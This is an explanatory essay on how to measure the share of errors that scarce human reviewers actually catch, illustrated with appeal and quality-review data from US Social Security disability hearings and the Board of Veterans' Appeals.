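# How Much Error Correction Scarce Human Reviewers Can Deliver in High-Volume Decision Systems

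## How to tell what reviewers catch

In human review, a person checks decisions that another person or a machine has made and changes the wrong ones. Courts of appeal are the most familiar example. Benefit agencies, patent offices, health insurers and social media companies also review decisions, and people now check the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. These systems can produce thousands or millions of decisions a year but have few reviewers, so most decisions are never reviewed.

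Review is usually measured by the share of checked decisions that reviewers overturn. This share is easy to calculate, but it is a poor guide to how many mistakes reviewers catch.

### Terms and a worked example

A *first decision* is one that a person or machine makes and a reviewer may later check. The *appeal rate* is the share of adverse first decisions that the affected people challenge. Cases can also reach a reviewer by *escalation*, when an automated check or an earlier reviewer flags them. The reviewer may let the decision stand, overturn it, or *remand* the case, which means sending it back for a new decision without deciding who should win. The *reversal rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer overturns.

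Anyone with the case records can count those. The remaining terms require knowing which decisions were wrong, which is harder. *Coverage* is the share of wrong decisions that reach a reviewer. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong decisions reaching a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. The *catch rate* is the share of all wrong decisions that review corrects. A *false reversal* is a correct decision that a reviewer overturns.

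If there are W wrong decisions, A of them reach a reviewer and the reviewer corrects C, then C/W = (A/W) × (C/A), because the A cancels. In words:

catch rate = coverage × detection rate

Take an invented agency that turns down 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly.

| First decisions | Number | Appealed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Right | 900 | 60 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 36 |

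The appeal rate is 10% and the reversal rate is 36%. Coverage is 40% and the detection rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, so the catch rate is 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%. Even perfect reviewers could not have caught more than 40%, because 60 of the 100 wrong decisions never reached them. Six of the 36 reversals are mistakes. The agency therefore ends with 76 wrong decisions, including 70 of the original 100 that nobody corrected and 6 that the reviewers created.

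Now suppose the agency had got 400 claims wrong, and none of the extra 300 claimants appealed. The reviewers would see the same 100 appeals and overturn the same 36, so the reversal rate would still be 36%. But the catch rate would be 30 out of 400, or 7.5%. Nobody looking only at the appeals could tell the two situations apart. This distortion is called a *selection effect*, and it arises because reviewed cases are not a random sample of all cases.

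### Reading a reversal rate

Things are not much better if we care only about the appealed cases. Write w for the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, d for the detection rate, and f for the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns. Then

reversal rate = w × d + (1 − w) × f

which in the example is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.36. That is one published number and three unknowns.

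Both bad first decisions and well-chosen appeals raise w. An experiment in *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) illustrates how much the system that makes the first decisions can affect the success rate of appeals. Participants received school places under one of two standard matching procedures, deferred acceptance or immediate acceptance, and could appeal against rejections. Under the same appeal rule, 16% of appeals succeeded after deferred acceptance and 46% after immediate acceptance. Participants also filed more appeals under deferred acceptance (six or seven over ten rounds, compared with about four), but only because they had more opportunities to appeal.

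A lenient reviewer, who needs less evidence to overturn a decision, also raises the reversal rate. Psychologists study yes-or-no judgements with signal detection theory. As Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, the theory separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell the two kinds of case apart) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before saying yes). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the same theory to people who monitor AI systems. If the invented reviewers kept the same skill but became quicker to overturn decisions, then under the theory's standard assumptions they might correct 36 of the 40 wrong decisions and overturn 15 of the 60 right ones, for a reversal rate of 51%. If they became more reluctant, they might correct 20 and wrongly overturn one or two, for a rate of about 21%. A detection rate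 therefore means little without the number of false reversals, since a reviewer who overturns everything has a detection rate of 100%.

Differences of this size occur in practice. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found that the share of typical disability claims that judges allowed ranged from 37% to 82%, depending on the judge. Judges that far apart cannot all be right, but we can't tell from the spread alone which of them are wrong.

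New evidence also makes it harder to count the errors that reviewers catch. In the online marketplace disputes that *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2021) examines, a second human agent often reversed the initial decision in an appealed case, sometimes after seeing new information. In those cases, the initial decision may have been reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Appealed disputes were also harder in general. Software built to predict the outcomes was right in 96% of cases without an appeal, 88% with one and 80% with two.

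Sometimes a reversal reflects only a disagreement between the reviewer and the original decision-maker. Justice Robert Jackson, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953), attributed reversals to differences in outlook between judges on different courts and warned that reversal "is not proof that justice is thereby better done."

Low rates of appeal or reversal are also hard to interpret. Shavell argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006) that the threat of an appeal makes people decide better in the first place, so a well-run system may have few appeals. But tired or hurried reviewers also produce low reversal rates. If false reversals are negligible, a 9% reversal rate could mean that reviewers correct 90% of the wrong decisions appealed to them when 10% of appeals have merit, or only 15% when 60% have merit.

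There is a plausible mechanism for the bad version. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, points out that people who appeal in US courts win less than 10% of the time, so a judge short of time could lean on that base rate and affirm. Laboratory work points the same way. Caruso and colleagues report that when targets in a visual search become rare, miss rates rise from about 10% to 30–40% or more, mostly because searchers demand more evidence before saying yes and not because they see less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Reading a case file is not the same as scanning an X-ray, so how far this carries over is a guess. If it does carry over, better first decisions would come with worse detection of the errors that remain. (The popular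 finding that judges' rulings shift with the time since their last meal should carry little weight here. As Howell notes, nobody has replicated it.)

### Shavell's case for letting losers choose

If reviewers can look at only a tenth of the decisions, somebody has to choose which ones. Legal systems mostly leave that choice to the losing parties. The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell gives the standard economic defence of this in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). An agency could spend its money on better first decisions, but it would then pay extra in every case. Shavell argues that an appeals body hears only some of the cases, and that because losers have information about errors, their choices direct it at low cost to the decisions that need correcting.

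The mechanism is a comparison that each loser makes. Appealing has a cost, c. The expected return is the chance of a reversal multiplied by what a reversal is worth; call it E if the first decision was an error and N if it was not. Reviewers with any skill overturn wrong decisions more often than right ones, so E is larger than N. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, states the condition for perfect sorting:

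E > c > N

If an appeal costs more than the expected gain from contesting a right decision (N) but less than the expected gain from contesting a wrong one (E), people appeal if, and only if, the decision was wrong. Suppose the invented reviewers handle a claim worth $10,000 and overturn 75% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. E is then $7,500 and N is $1,000. If an appeal cost only $400, everyone who lost would file, but with an added $1,000 fee, only those who were wrongly denied would. If an appeal cost $9,000, nobody would file, but with a $3,000 subsidy, those who were wrongly denied would.

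Sorting cases before review could save reviewers a lot of work. With perfect sorting, they would receive only the 100 wrong decisions and correct 75 of them. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would take ten times the work and correct the same 75, but it would also overturn 90 right decisions. The agency would finish with 115 wrong decisions, up from 100. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, review does more good than harm only when w × d is greater than (1 − w) × f. For these reviewers, that means more than about 12% of the cases they review must be wrong.

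Something like this may have happened in US disability benefits. GAO's *Results of Required Reviews of Administrative Law Judge Decisions* describes a programme that checked random samples of disability awards before payment. In fiscal year 1985 analysts reviewed 6,000 awards, and the agency let 91% of them go through. But federal courts upheld only 12 of the 136 reversals by the agency's Appeals Council that came before them. Those 136 were not a random sample of the reversals, so 12 out of 136 is not an accuracy rate, but it is still a reason for concern.

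Shavell's argument holds outside the model only if losers can tell whether the decision was wrong, which is hard for someone who received a form letter. The cost of an appeal also has to suit every claimant. A $3,000 appeal can separate people who were wronged from people who weren't when their claims are worth $10,000, but it shuts out everyone with a $1,500 claim, wronged or not. Shavell's original article treats both imperfect information and differences between litigants as complications.

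Losers also pay only their own costs when they appeal, not those of the other side or the court. Shavell's *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010) accepts that this leads people to appeal too often, and estimates that about three-quarters of US appeals fail. Under perfect sorting, every appeal would have merit, so the reversal rate would equal the detection rate. The high failure rate therefore means that many appeals lacked merit, that the courts missed most of the errors before them, or some of both.

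Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, raised a more theoretical objection. If only wronged people appeal, a rational judge will notice this and reverse every decision that is appealed. Then everyone has a reason to appeal, and appeals no longer separate the wronged from the rest. Shavell's answer is that judges decide on the trial record and do not draw inferences from the fact of an appeal. The teachers of civil procedure he asked agreed that a judge who cited that fact would be acting improperly. Schwartz had already objected that judges would have reason to break this rule. Shavell's argument seems stronger for real courts, since the temptation Howell describes is the opposite one, to assume that appeals are hopeless.

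Money is probably the bigger problem. In Hübert's (2019) formal model, an unbiased trial judge who dislikes being overturned strongly enough ends up favouring the side with more resources. Judges in the model can also put less effort into getting cases right because losers can appeal.

### Ways to measure a catch rate, from strongest to weakest

With **planted errors**, researchers insert mistakes on purpose and count how many the reviewers find. This method ranks first because it is the only one in which the researcher knows the truth for certain. A journal invited 607 reviewers to a test of medical peer review, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, and gave them reports of three clinical trials with nine major errors added. *Keep calm and carry on* puts the average number found at between 2.58 and about 3, depending on the report. The reviewers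 had been asked to look for flaws, and they found roughly 30% of them.

Planting errors usually measures the detection rate rather than the catch rate, because the planted errors go straight to the reviewer. Measuring coverage as well would require planting errors upstream and tracking which ones reach a reviewer. This is feasible with test cases fed to a machine, but indefensible if it means refusing benefits to real people who qualify.

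Planting errors also changes how well reviewers detect real ones. Airport scanners in many countries use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into images of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a laboratory version on students looking for a letter T among Ls. Mixing 50 planted targets into 250 ordinary trials raised detection in the ordinary trials. In a follow-up with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. A score based on planted errors may therefore overstate how well reviewers do when nothing is planted, and it applies mainly to errors that resemble the planted ones. The same caution applies to tests that plant harmful commands among those that AI agents ask people to approve.

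**Random assignment to review** uses a lottery to decide which cases get reviewed, and researchers compare the outcomes of the two groups. They don't need to know which decisions were wrong, and a difference too large for chance must come from the review. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, used such a lottery at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals and found that the selected cases fared no better than the rest. However, the comparison shows only the net effect. In the invented agency, it would show that errors fell from 100 to 76, but not that review corrected 30 errors and introduced 6 new ones.

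**Blind second review of a random sample.** In a *random audit*, people who do not know what the earlier deciders concluded review randomly chosen cases. It is the only design on the list that directly estimates the catch rate for a system's real mistakes, whether or not anyone appealed them. If an audit of 200 of the invented agency's 1,000 decisions found 20 wrong first decisions, 6 of which the ordinary reviewers had already corrected, the estimated catch rate would be 30%.

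Auditing ranks below the other two methods because it relies on the auditors' judgment of what counts as wrong. If they wrongly marked 5% of the 900 right decisions as errors, they would add 45 false errors to the 100 real ones, and the apparent catch rate would drop from 30% to about 21%. Audits also need to be larger than one might expect, because only the wrong decisions count towards the estimate. If reviewers caught six of 20 wrong decisions, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

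Someone also has to use the results. The disability programme above drew its cases at random, but GAO found that the reviews did not assess the overall accuracy of the judges' decisions. They also covered only awards, so they could not reveal wrongly refused claims. The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, advises agencies to consider combining random samples with peer review and targeted checks. That seems sensible because no single method covers everything.

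**Sudden changes in workload.** When caseloads jump or a legislature adds judges, researchers can check whether the reversal rate changes. If the mix of incoming cases stays the same, a change in the rate reflects a change in the reviewers. This can show whether workload raises or lowers the reversal rate, but not how many errors reviewers were catching before the change.

The estimates also tend to be fragile. Howell used over 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts and found that each added judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.50 percentage points in the reversal rate, with a margin of error from −0.31 to +1.31. Only four of the courts had expanded by four or more seats. Howell also reran an earlier study by Huang, which found that reversals in civil appeals fell after a surge of immigration cases. Howell reproduced the result on Huang's data but not on a second database.

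**Published reversal counts** are the easiest evidence to get and the worst. The legal news site Above the Law (2021) assembled 252,703 appeal outcomes for 877 federal trial judges and still called the reversal rate an imperfect proxy for quality. Its "reversed" category includes decisions that the higher court overturned only in part or set aside. Howell counts remands as wins for the person appealing, although a remanded case can end in the same decision again. Courts are also more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse, which inflates any rate based on published opinions. Shavell's figure for US appeals implies that about a quarter succeed and Howell's is under a tenth, so the rate depends heavily on which courts and outcomes are counted.

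In *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (English translation, 2019), the nineteenth-century French mathematician Cournot tried to estimate how accurate courts were from how often France's high court annulled their judgments. If a lower court is right with probability V, the high court is right with probability H, and their mistakes are independent, the two disagree with probability V + H − 2VH. For one group of lower tribunals, the annulment rate was 46.7%, which Cournot treated as provisional. This gave him one equation with two unknowns, so he tried two extremes. If the high court never erred, the tribunals had decided 53% of the contested cases correctly; if it erred as often as they did, they had decided 63% correctly. Their true accuracy lies between those figures only if the high court was at least as accurate as the tribunals, which no count of annulments could establish.

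## Social Security disability: four levels of appeal

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) publishes reversal counts for its disability appeals. Some go back to 2010, far enough to compare busy years with quiet ones. SSA runs two disability programmes. Disability Insurance covers people with a long enough work record, and Supplemental Security Income covers people with little income and few savings. Both use the same medical test for adults. A condition must keep them from any substantial paid work, and it must have lasted a year or be likely to last a year or end in death.

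### Who decides, and how much time they have

As GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) describes the process, a state agency makes the first decision, usually with a disability examiner and a medical consultant reviewing the records together. A claimant they turn down can ask for reconsideration by a different examiner. The next step is a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for SSA but is legally protected from pressure over individual decisions. The judge can hear the claimant in person, take new evidence and question medical and job-market experts. A claimant who loses there can ask the Appeals Council, an appellate body inside SSA, to review the decision, and can then sue in federal district court.

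The Social Security Administration reports average processing times for fiscal 2025 of 226 days for a first decision, 241 for a reconsideration and 284 for a hearing. At those averages, a claimant who needed all three would have waited more than two years.

Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, estimate that a judge spends about two and a half hours on a case and that the staff member who drafts a denial spends another eight. At the Appeals Council, an analyst spends about four hours on a case. An adjudicator then decides between five and 12 cases a day, or one every 40 to 96 minutes in an eight-hour day. Gelbach and Marcus also estimate that disability cases occupy the equivalent of 44 district judges, a figure they call generous. Across the 19,222 cases that ended in the year to June 2015, that is less than five hours of a judge's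 time per case, excluding clerks' time.

### The funnel in fiscal 2025

The table gives SSA's counts for fiscal 2025. The last column is calculated from those counts and compares the number of cases at each level with the number of refusals at the level below.

| Level | Cases decided | Outcome | Cases per 100 refusals one level down |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 2,246,542 | 64% denied | – |
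| Reconsideration | 584,625 | 16% allowed | 41 |
| Hearing | 277,740 | 50% allowed, 33% denied | 57 |
| Appeals Council | 83,759 | 15% remanded, 1% allowed | 91 |
| Federal court | 13,587 | 65% remanded, 1% allowed | 19 |

The figure of 91 is too high, because claimants can also appeal when a judge dismisses a case without deciding it. It drops to 60 if we count as refusals all the hearing cases that judges neither allowed nor denied.

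Most corrections happen at hearings, where judges awarded benefits in about 139,000 cases. The Appeals Council and the courts together awarded them directly in fewer than 1,000. These two upper levels mostly send cases back to the same corps of judges, about 21,400 of them that year.

Judges denied about 91,700 claims at hearings in the same year, and the courts reviewed only about 15 cases for every 100 hearing denials. The courts reversed or sent back about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed, the highest rate at any level of appeal, but that came to about ten cases per 100 hearing denials.

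The published counts don't show how many of the other 85 denials, which did not reach a court, were flawed. If they were flawed as often as the 15 that did, coverage at this level was 15%, and judges would have sent back 66 of every 100 hearing denials if they had seen them all. If none of the 85 were flawed, coverage was 100%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because people drop out for reasons that have little to do with the merits. Gelbach and Marcus note that a claimant whose health has worsened can file a new claim, but only by abandoning any pending appeal. Lawyers also have a financial reason to prefer hearings, since a court case takes them much longer. Some claimants die before their case is resolved. According to GAO, this happened to 1.2% of applicants who appealed between fiscal 2008 and 2019.

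The court figures also give a rough check on the Appeals Council, which had let all 13,587 of those decisions stand. Suppose both bodies were right whenever they remanded a case or awarded benefits, and the year's counts cover the same cases. The Appeals Council then found about 13,400 flawed decisions and missed at least the 9,000 that the courts found afterwards. Its detection rate would be at most 60%, and lower if it also missed flaws in cases that never went to court.

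Leniency may be part of the reason federal courts send back cases that the Appeals Council let stand, but it can't be the whole reason. Federal judges see only the cases that claimants choose to bring, and one administrative law judge told Gelbach and Marcus that a claim looks more borderline to someone who also sees the stronger ones. But SSA itself asks the court to send the case back in about 15% of court cases, and it does so only when its own lawyer and the Appeals Council agree that they can't defend the decision. The Appeals Council had already had a chance to catch the problem in those cases.

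### Why a reversal may not mean an error

Each year's counts mix claimants who applied in different years. Someone who lost a hearing in 2025 had probably applied in 2023 or earlier, and the courts were working on even older cases. If judges issued more denials in those earlier years, fewer than 15 in every 100 reached a court. The mismatch can be large. In fiscal 2022, according to the Social Security Administration's *Court Remands and New Court Cases Filed*, the courts sent back 14,856 cases while claimants filed only 12,789 new ones.

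An award after a remand doesn't prove that the judge's denial was wrong. Gelbach and Marcus cite a 2007 GAO finding that 66% of claimants who won a court remand eventually received benefits. For their cost estimates, they assume that judges grant a quarter of those awards to people who aren't disabled, to be rid of troublesome cases, but nobody has measured that share.

The facts can also change between one level and the next. An examiner may rightly refuse a claimant whose back gets worse over the following two years, and a judge may then rightly allow the claim. New evidence has the same effect. For the Social Security Administration's *The Bellmon Report*, sent to Congress in 1982, officials took a set of hearing cases and removed everything that came from the claimant's appearance in person. Other judges then decided the cases on paper. The original judges had allowed more than 60%, and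 the new ones allowed 46%. When officials also took out all evidence added after the state agency's final decision, the rate fell to 31%. So about half of the awards seem to have depended on information that the state examiners never had. (Some of the first drop may be due to the change of judge.)

In the main part of that study, a rare example of blind second review, two SSA units each decided 3,600 recent hearing cases again without knowing the result. The judges had allowed 64% of the claims. One unit, the Appeals Council, applied the same rules as the judges and allowed 48%. The other applied the state agencies' rules and allowed 13%. The gap between 48% and 13% suggests that many hearing reversals at the time reflected different rules rather than careless examiners.

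The Appeals Council would have allowed 21% of the claims that judges had denied. In its ordinary work, it allowed or remanded only 16% of appeals in fiscal 2025, even though people who appeal ought to have better cases than a random sample of those who lost. This is possibly because the Council ordinarily reviews whether the judge's decision was sound instead of deciding the claim anew. But the two figures are more than 40 years apart, so the comparison is only suggestive.

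It would also have denied 37% of the claims that judges had allowed. The appeals process almost never reveals these possible errors, because the government cannot appeal when a judge awards benefits. A wrong award is reviewed only if SSA selects the case itself.

### Five hundred cases a year

In 2007, facing a large backlog, SSA asked every full-time judge to issue 500 to 700 dispositions (decisions or dismissals) a year. Officials told GAO that most judges were already issuing 500. SSA kept no record of the data it used, and GAO found that between 34% and 43% of judges had reached 500 in the three years up to 2007. GAO's count includes judges who worked only part of the year, which lowers the percentages a little, but probably not by enough to make the officials' claim true. The Medicare, veterans' and labour agencies, which have the most such judges after SSA, set no individual target.

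Meeting the target of 700 cases at two and a half hours each takes 1,750 hours, which is most of a working year. *Statement of the Association of Administrative Law Judges* (Frye, 2013) attributes the two-and-a-half-hour figure to agency officials and describes it as the most that judges should spend on a case. In this testimony to Congress, Frye, then the association's president, said that most judges who met the target would admit they could not adequately review all the evidence.

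The association is a union and was in dispute with SSA over the target, so its testimony needs some outside support, which GAO's figures on file size provide. The average case file grew from 166 pages in fiscal 2008 to 940 in fiscal 2020. A judge who spent the full two and a half hours reading would have had 54 seconds per page in 2008 and less than 10 seconds in 2020, with no time left for the hearing. SSA officials replied that judges have found efficient ways to handle large files. Judges told GAO that they can't skim, because a few sentences in hundreds of pages of medical notes may change the outcome.

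GAO also surveyed the judges in six hearing offices, and 47 of the 54 who answered said the expectation was too high. GAO notes that the six offices do not represent the whole country. The judges were also assessing their own quota, which may have biased their answers toward calling it too high.

Among judges available for the whole year, 81% reached the target of 500 in fiscal 2019 and 18% did in fiscal 2020, when the pandemic closed hearing offices. In an August 2024 update, GAO reported that SSA still considered the target reasonable but was not holding judges to it, because there had been too few cases for several years. That shortage may be easing. Figures from Chronicle Legal, a website that compiles SSA data, imply about 297 decisions per judge in fiscal 2025 and 355 in the 12 months to July 2026, with about 100 fewer judges in the later period.

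### Do faster judges make more mistakes?

Judges differ enough for speed to matter. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012), each judge's output in fiscal 2010 ranged from one disposition to 3,620. Among judges with at least 200 dispositions, the share of claims allowed ranged from 8.6% to 99.7%. One hearing office in the Dallas region had a judge who allowed 9% and another who allowed 95%. Offices generally assign cases at random, so differences between claimants can't easily explain that gap. The extremes were similar in Chronicle Legal's figures for the year to July 2026, at 8.6% and 98.2%.

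GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) used a statistical model to hold the claimant, the office and other factors constant. It found that the chance of winning a typical claim differed by as much as 46 percentage points between judges at the 5th and 95th percentiles. This comparison leaves out the most extreme judges, who would exaggerate the variation.

The inspector general's staff looked for a link between judges' allowance rates and the number of cases they decided. They took the 12 judges with the highest allowance rates and the 12 with the lowest, and compared each judge's total with the average for the other judges in the same office. Nine of the 12 generous judges decided more cases than their colleagues, and eight of the 12 strict ones decided fewer. If the number of cases decided were unrelated to allowance rates, a pattern at least that strong would appear about 3% of the time.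 But one of the nine exceeded the average by only one case, 446 to 445, and a strict judge in Shreveport decided 1,274 cases when the other judges there averaged 504.

A hurried judge might grant a claim to save time. SSA estimated that staff need about four hours to draft a fully favourable decision and eight to draft a denial, and an award can't come back on appeal. Frye quotes a chief judge of a hearing office who said that when goals are too high, "the easiest thing to do is to grant a case."

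None of this shows that the fast judges were wrong. The Bellmon Report comes closer. It found that awards by judges with high allowance rates were wrong more often than awards by stricter judges, if the Appeals Council's blind decisions are taken as correct. Even together, the two findings do not show that fast judges award benefits to the wrong people, because they concern different judges almost 30 years apart, and the Bellmon finding is about allowance rates, not output.

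Other evidence is no stronger. A House committee's 2014 staff report blamed the target for improper awards and recommended an independent study of how long cases take, but SSA declined to do one, according to GAO. The judges' association commissioned its own study, which relied on 31 judges who chose to respond. GAO's 2017 model showed no relation between an office's backlog and its allowance rate, but backlog measures the workload of an office rather than of a judge, and the allowance rate doesn't show how many decisions were wrong.

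SSA could have answered the question by rechecking a random sample of each judge's awards and denials and comparing the results with output, since it already assigns most cases at random. It did check both kinds of decision for fiscal 2009 to 2015, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Data for Disability Case Review of Administrative Law Judge Hearing Decisions*, but it published only national results, and by 2019 it had stopped. To rate individual judges, SSA relies on appeals. It calculates an "agree rate" for each judge from the Appeals Council's actions on appealed cases (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2017). This measure has the selection effect built in, because claimants appeal only denials and dismissals, so a judge who wrongly allows almost everything will rarely be checked. If time pressure mainly produces wrong awards, the agree rate will miss most of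 the resulting errors.

GAO found that SSA was running five kinds of quality review of hearing decisions, at a cost of at least $11 million in fiscal 2016, and had never evaluated whether they worked. SSA cut back two of the five that year so that staff could help decide claims faster.

### The Appeals Council in busy and quiet years

The Appeals Council's caseload has swung widely since 2010, which allows a different test. If reviewers with more cases catch fewer errors, the Council should grant review in a smaller share of cases in busy years. Granting review means either remanding the case or issuing a new decision. These figures come from the Social Security Administration's *AC Grant Review Actions as a Percentage of All AC Dispositions*.

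| Fiscal year | Cases | Review granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 102,062 | 24.9% |
| 2013 | 176,251 | 19.0% |
| 2017 | 160,776 | 12.1% |
| 2019 | 144,193 | 16.8% |
| 2020 | 191,734 | 16.0% |
| 2024 | 73,834 | 19.3% |
| 2025 | 84,045 | 16.8% |

Nearly all of these interventions are remands, so a claimant who succeeds at the Appeals Council now almost always gets another hearing. By subtraction, the counts in the Social Security Administration's *AC Remands as a Percentage of all AC Dispositions* show that the Council issued its own decision in 3.2% of cases in 2010 and 1.3% in 2024.

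Taken alone, the data from 2010 to 2017 would support the workload explanation, since the caseload grew by 58% and the grant rate halved. The yearly changes also support it, since the grant rate moved in the opposite direction to the caseload in 11 of the 15 years after 2010.

In 2020, the busiest year in the series, the Appeals Council handled 19% more cases than in 2017 and granted review about a third more often. The recent years with fewer cases don't fit well either. In 2025 the Council had fewer than half as many cases as in 2020, but its grant rate was less than one percentage point higher. In 2024 it had 28% fewer cases than in 2010, yet the rate was 19%, not 25%. Across all 16 years the correlation between caseload and grant rate is only −0.27, so caseload accounts for about 7% of the variation.

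Even a strong correlation would prove little, because the series does not include the number of adjudicators or analysts and so can't show how much time each case received. Causation could also run in reverse. Turning down a request is probably quicker than explaining what a judge must redo, so an Appeals Council that turned down more requests would finish more cases.

The cases may have changed too. SSA officials told GAO that better training and quality checks had made judges more consistent, with the gap between them narrowing by five points from 2007 to 2015. If judges were also making fewer flawed denials, the grant rate would have fallen even if reviewers were as careful as before. The Appeals Council may also have changed its methods. In *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program*, Ray and Sklar (2019) recommend several ways to reduce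 backlogs and say that some have already proved effective at the Council.

Court remands provide a partial check. If the Appeals Council had let through a larger share of bad decisions in 2017 than in 2010, the courts should have sent more of them back. Assuming a case takes two years to get through court, the remands that the Social Security Administration counted in 2012 equal 8.6% of the cases in which the Appeals Council did not grant review in 2010. The matching figure for 2017 is 7.0%. Assuming no delay, the figures are 7.9% and 6.4%. The share fell under both assumptions, contrary to what the workload explanation predicts.

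That is weak evidence against the idea that overload had made the Appeals Council careless by 2017. Gelbach and Marcus argue that the supply of lawyers for court cases may not grow enough when an agency's decisions get worse. The Appeals Council could therefore have been missing more errors in 2017 without the courts seeing them.

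## Veterans' benefits: a randomised test of quality review

For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected a small share of its draft decisions for a team of attorneys to check for legal errors. It issued the rest without that check. Because the selection was random, researchers could later compare the two groups to find out whether the checks made a difference.

### The Board and the court above it

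The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays benefits to military veterans, and most disputes concern disability compensation. *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) describes a system in which non-attorney staff at 57 regional offices make the first decisions. Veterans who lose can appeal to the Board, whose judges make the final decision within the department. A Board judge can grant a claim, deny it, or remand it to the regional office for more evidence. The Board's staff attorneys draft the decisions, and the judges sign them.

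The judges have little time for each case. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article on the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) website, Daniel Ho and David Marcus write that a typical case involves thousands of pages of exhibits and that a judge must decide 25 to 30 cases a week. That allows 80 to 96 minutes per case in a 40-hour week. In 2007 the Board's chairman told Congress that the standard was 752 decisions a year, or about 15 a week, which would have allowed more than two and a half hours per case.

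Veterans who lose at the Board can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, an independent court that Congress created in 1988. Only denials can be appealed, so the court never sees the claims that the Board grants. Many cases end without a judge's decision. Almost every case first goes to mediation, according to *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda's 2023 testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO. If the veteran's representative and VA's lawyers agree that the Board must decide the case again, they file a joint motion and the clerk of the court sends the case back. Otherwise a judge decides, usually alone.

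The court rarely says that the Board reached the wrong result. According to the Board, the court reverses one or two dozen cases a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. Far more often, it remands because the Board did not explain its decision well enough. The law requires the Board to give the "reasons or bases" for its findings but does not define the phrase. In *Gilbert v. Derwinski* (1990), one of its first cases, the court held that the Board must account for the evidence it finds persuasive or unpersuasive. Ridgway and Ames attribute four-fifths of the court's remands to inadequate reasons or bases.

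### Checked and unchecked drafts compared

The Board set up its quality review programme in 1998, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). Its official goals were to measure how accurate the Board's decisions were and to reduce the number that the court sent back. A team of full-time attorneys reviewed between 5% and 10% of drafts, chosen at random. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

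Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to test whether this worked. One of the four authors, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office. They compared the selected drafts with the unselected ones on how often veterans appealed to the court and how often the court remanded. If the attorneys' memoranda had removed the kind of error the court objects to, the court should have sent back fewer of the selected cases. They found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands.

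They describe their estimates as precise, and the amount of data makes that believable. A 5% sample of 600,000 cases is 30,000 drafts. If veterans appeal about 8% of decisions, as they have in recent years, chance alone would rarely make the two groups' appeal rates differ by more than about 0.3 percentage points. The court would send back about three-quarters of those appeals, or roughly six in every 100 decisions. A review that prevented even one in ten of those remands should therefore have shown up in the data.

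A smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed. The Board's published accuracy rates imply that the attorneys found errors in only five to nine of every 100 drafts they read. If veterans would have appealed those drafts at the usual rate, the programme would have prevented at most 0.4 to 0.7 appeals per 100 drafts read, even if the judges had fixed every error the attorneys flagged.

### How an accuracy rate can discourage corrections

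Ho and colleagues conclude from the Board's internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because measuring accuracy conflicted with correcting errors. If attorneys applied a strict standard, they would write more memoranda and give judges more errors to fix, but every draft with an error lowered the accuracy rate that the Board published. Flagging only the clearest errors would make the Board look better but leave more mistakes in its decisions.

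The attorneys applied the lenient standard. Ho and Marcus report that the attorneys found defective explanations one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When the attorneys passed a draft as free of error and the veteran appealed, the court sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time.

A stricter standard would have been embarrassing. If the attorneys had flagged 36% of drafts instead of 6%, an accuracy rate of 94% would have become 64%. (The true figure for all decisions may well lie between the two, since the decisions that veterans appeal are probably worse than average.)

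For over a decade, the Board reported accuracy of between 91% and 95% to Congress and the public. Ho told Stanford News that such performance measures affect how much funding the agency receives. In 2010, VA's own general counsel questioned the figure because the court was remanding so many cases. Ames said the Board was wasting talented attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems."

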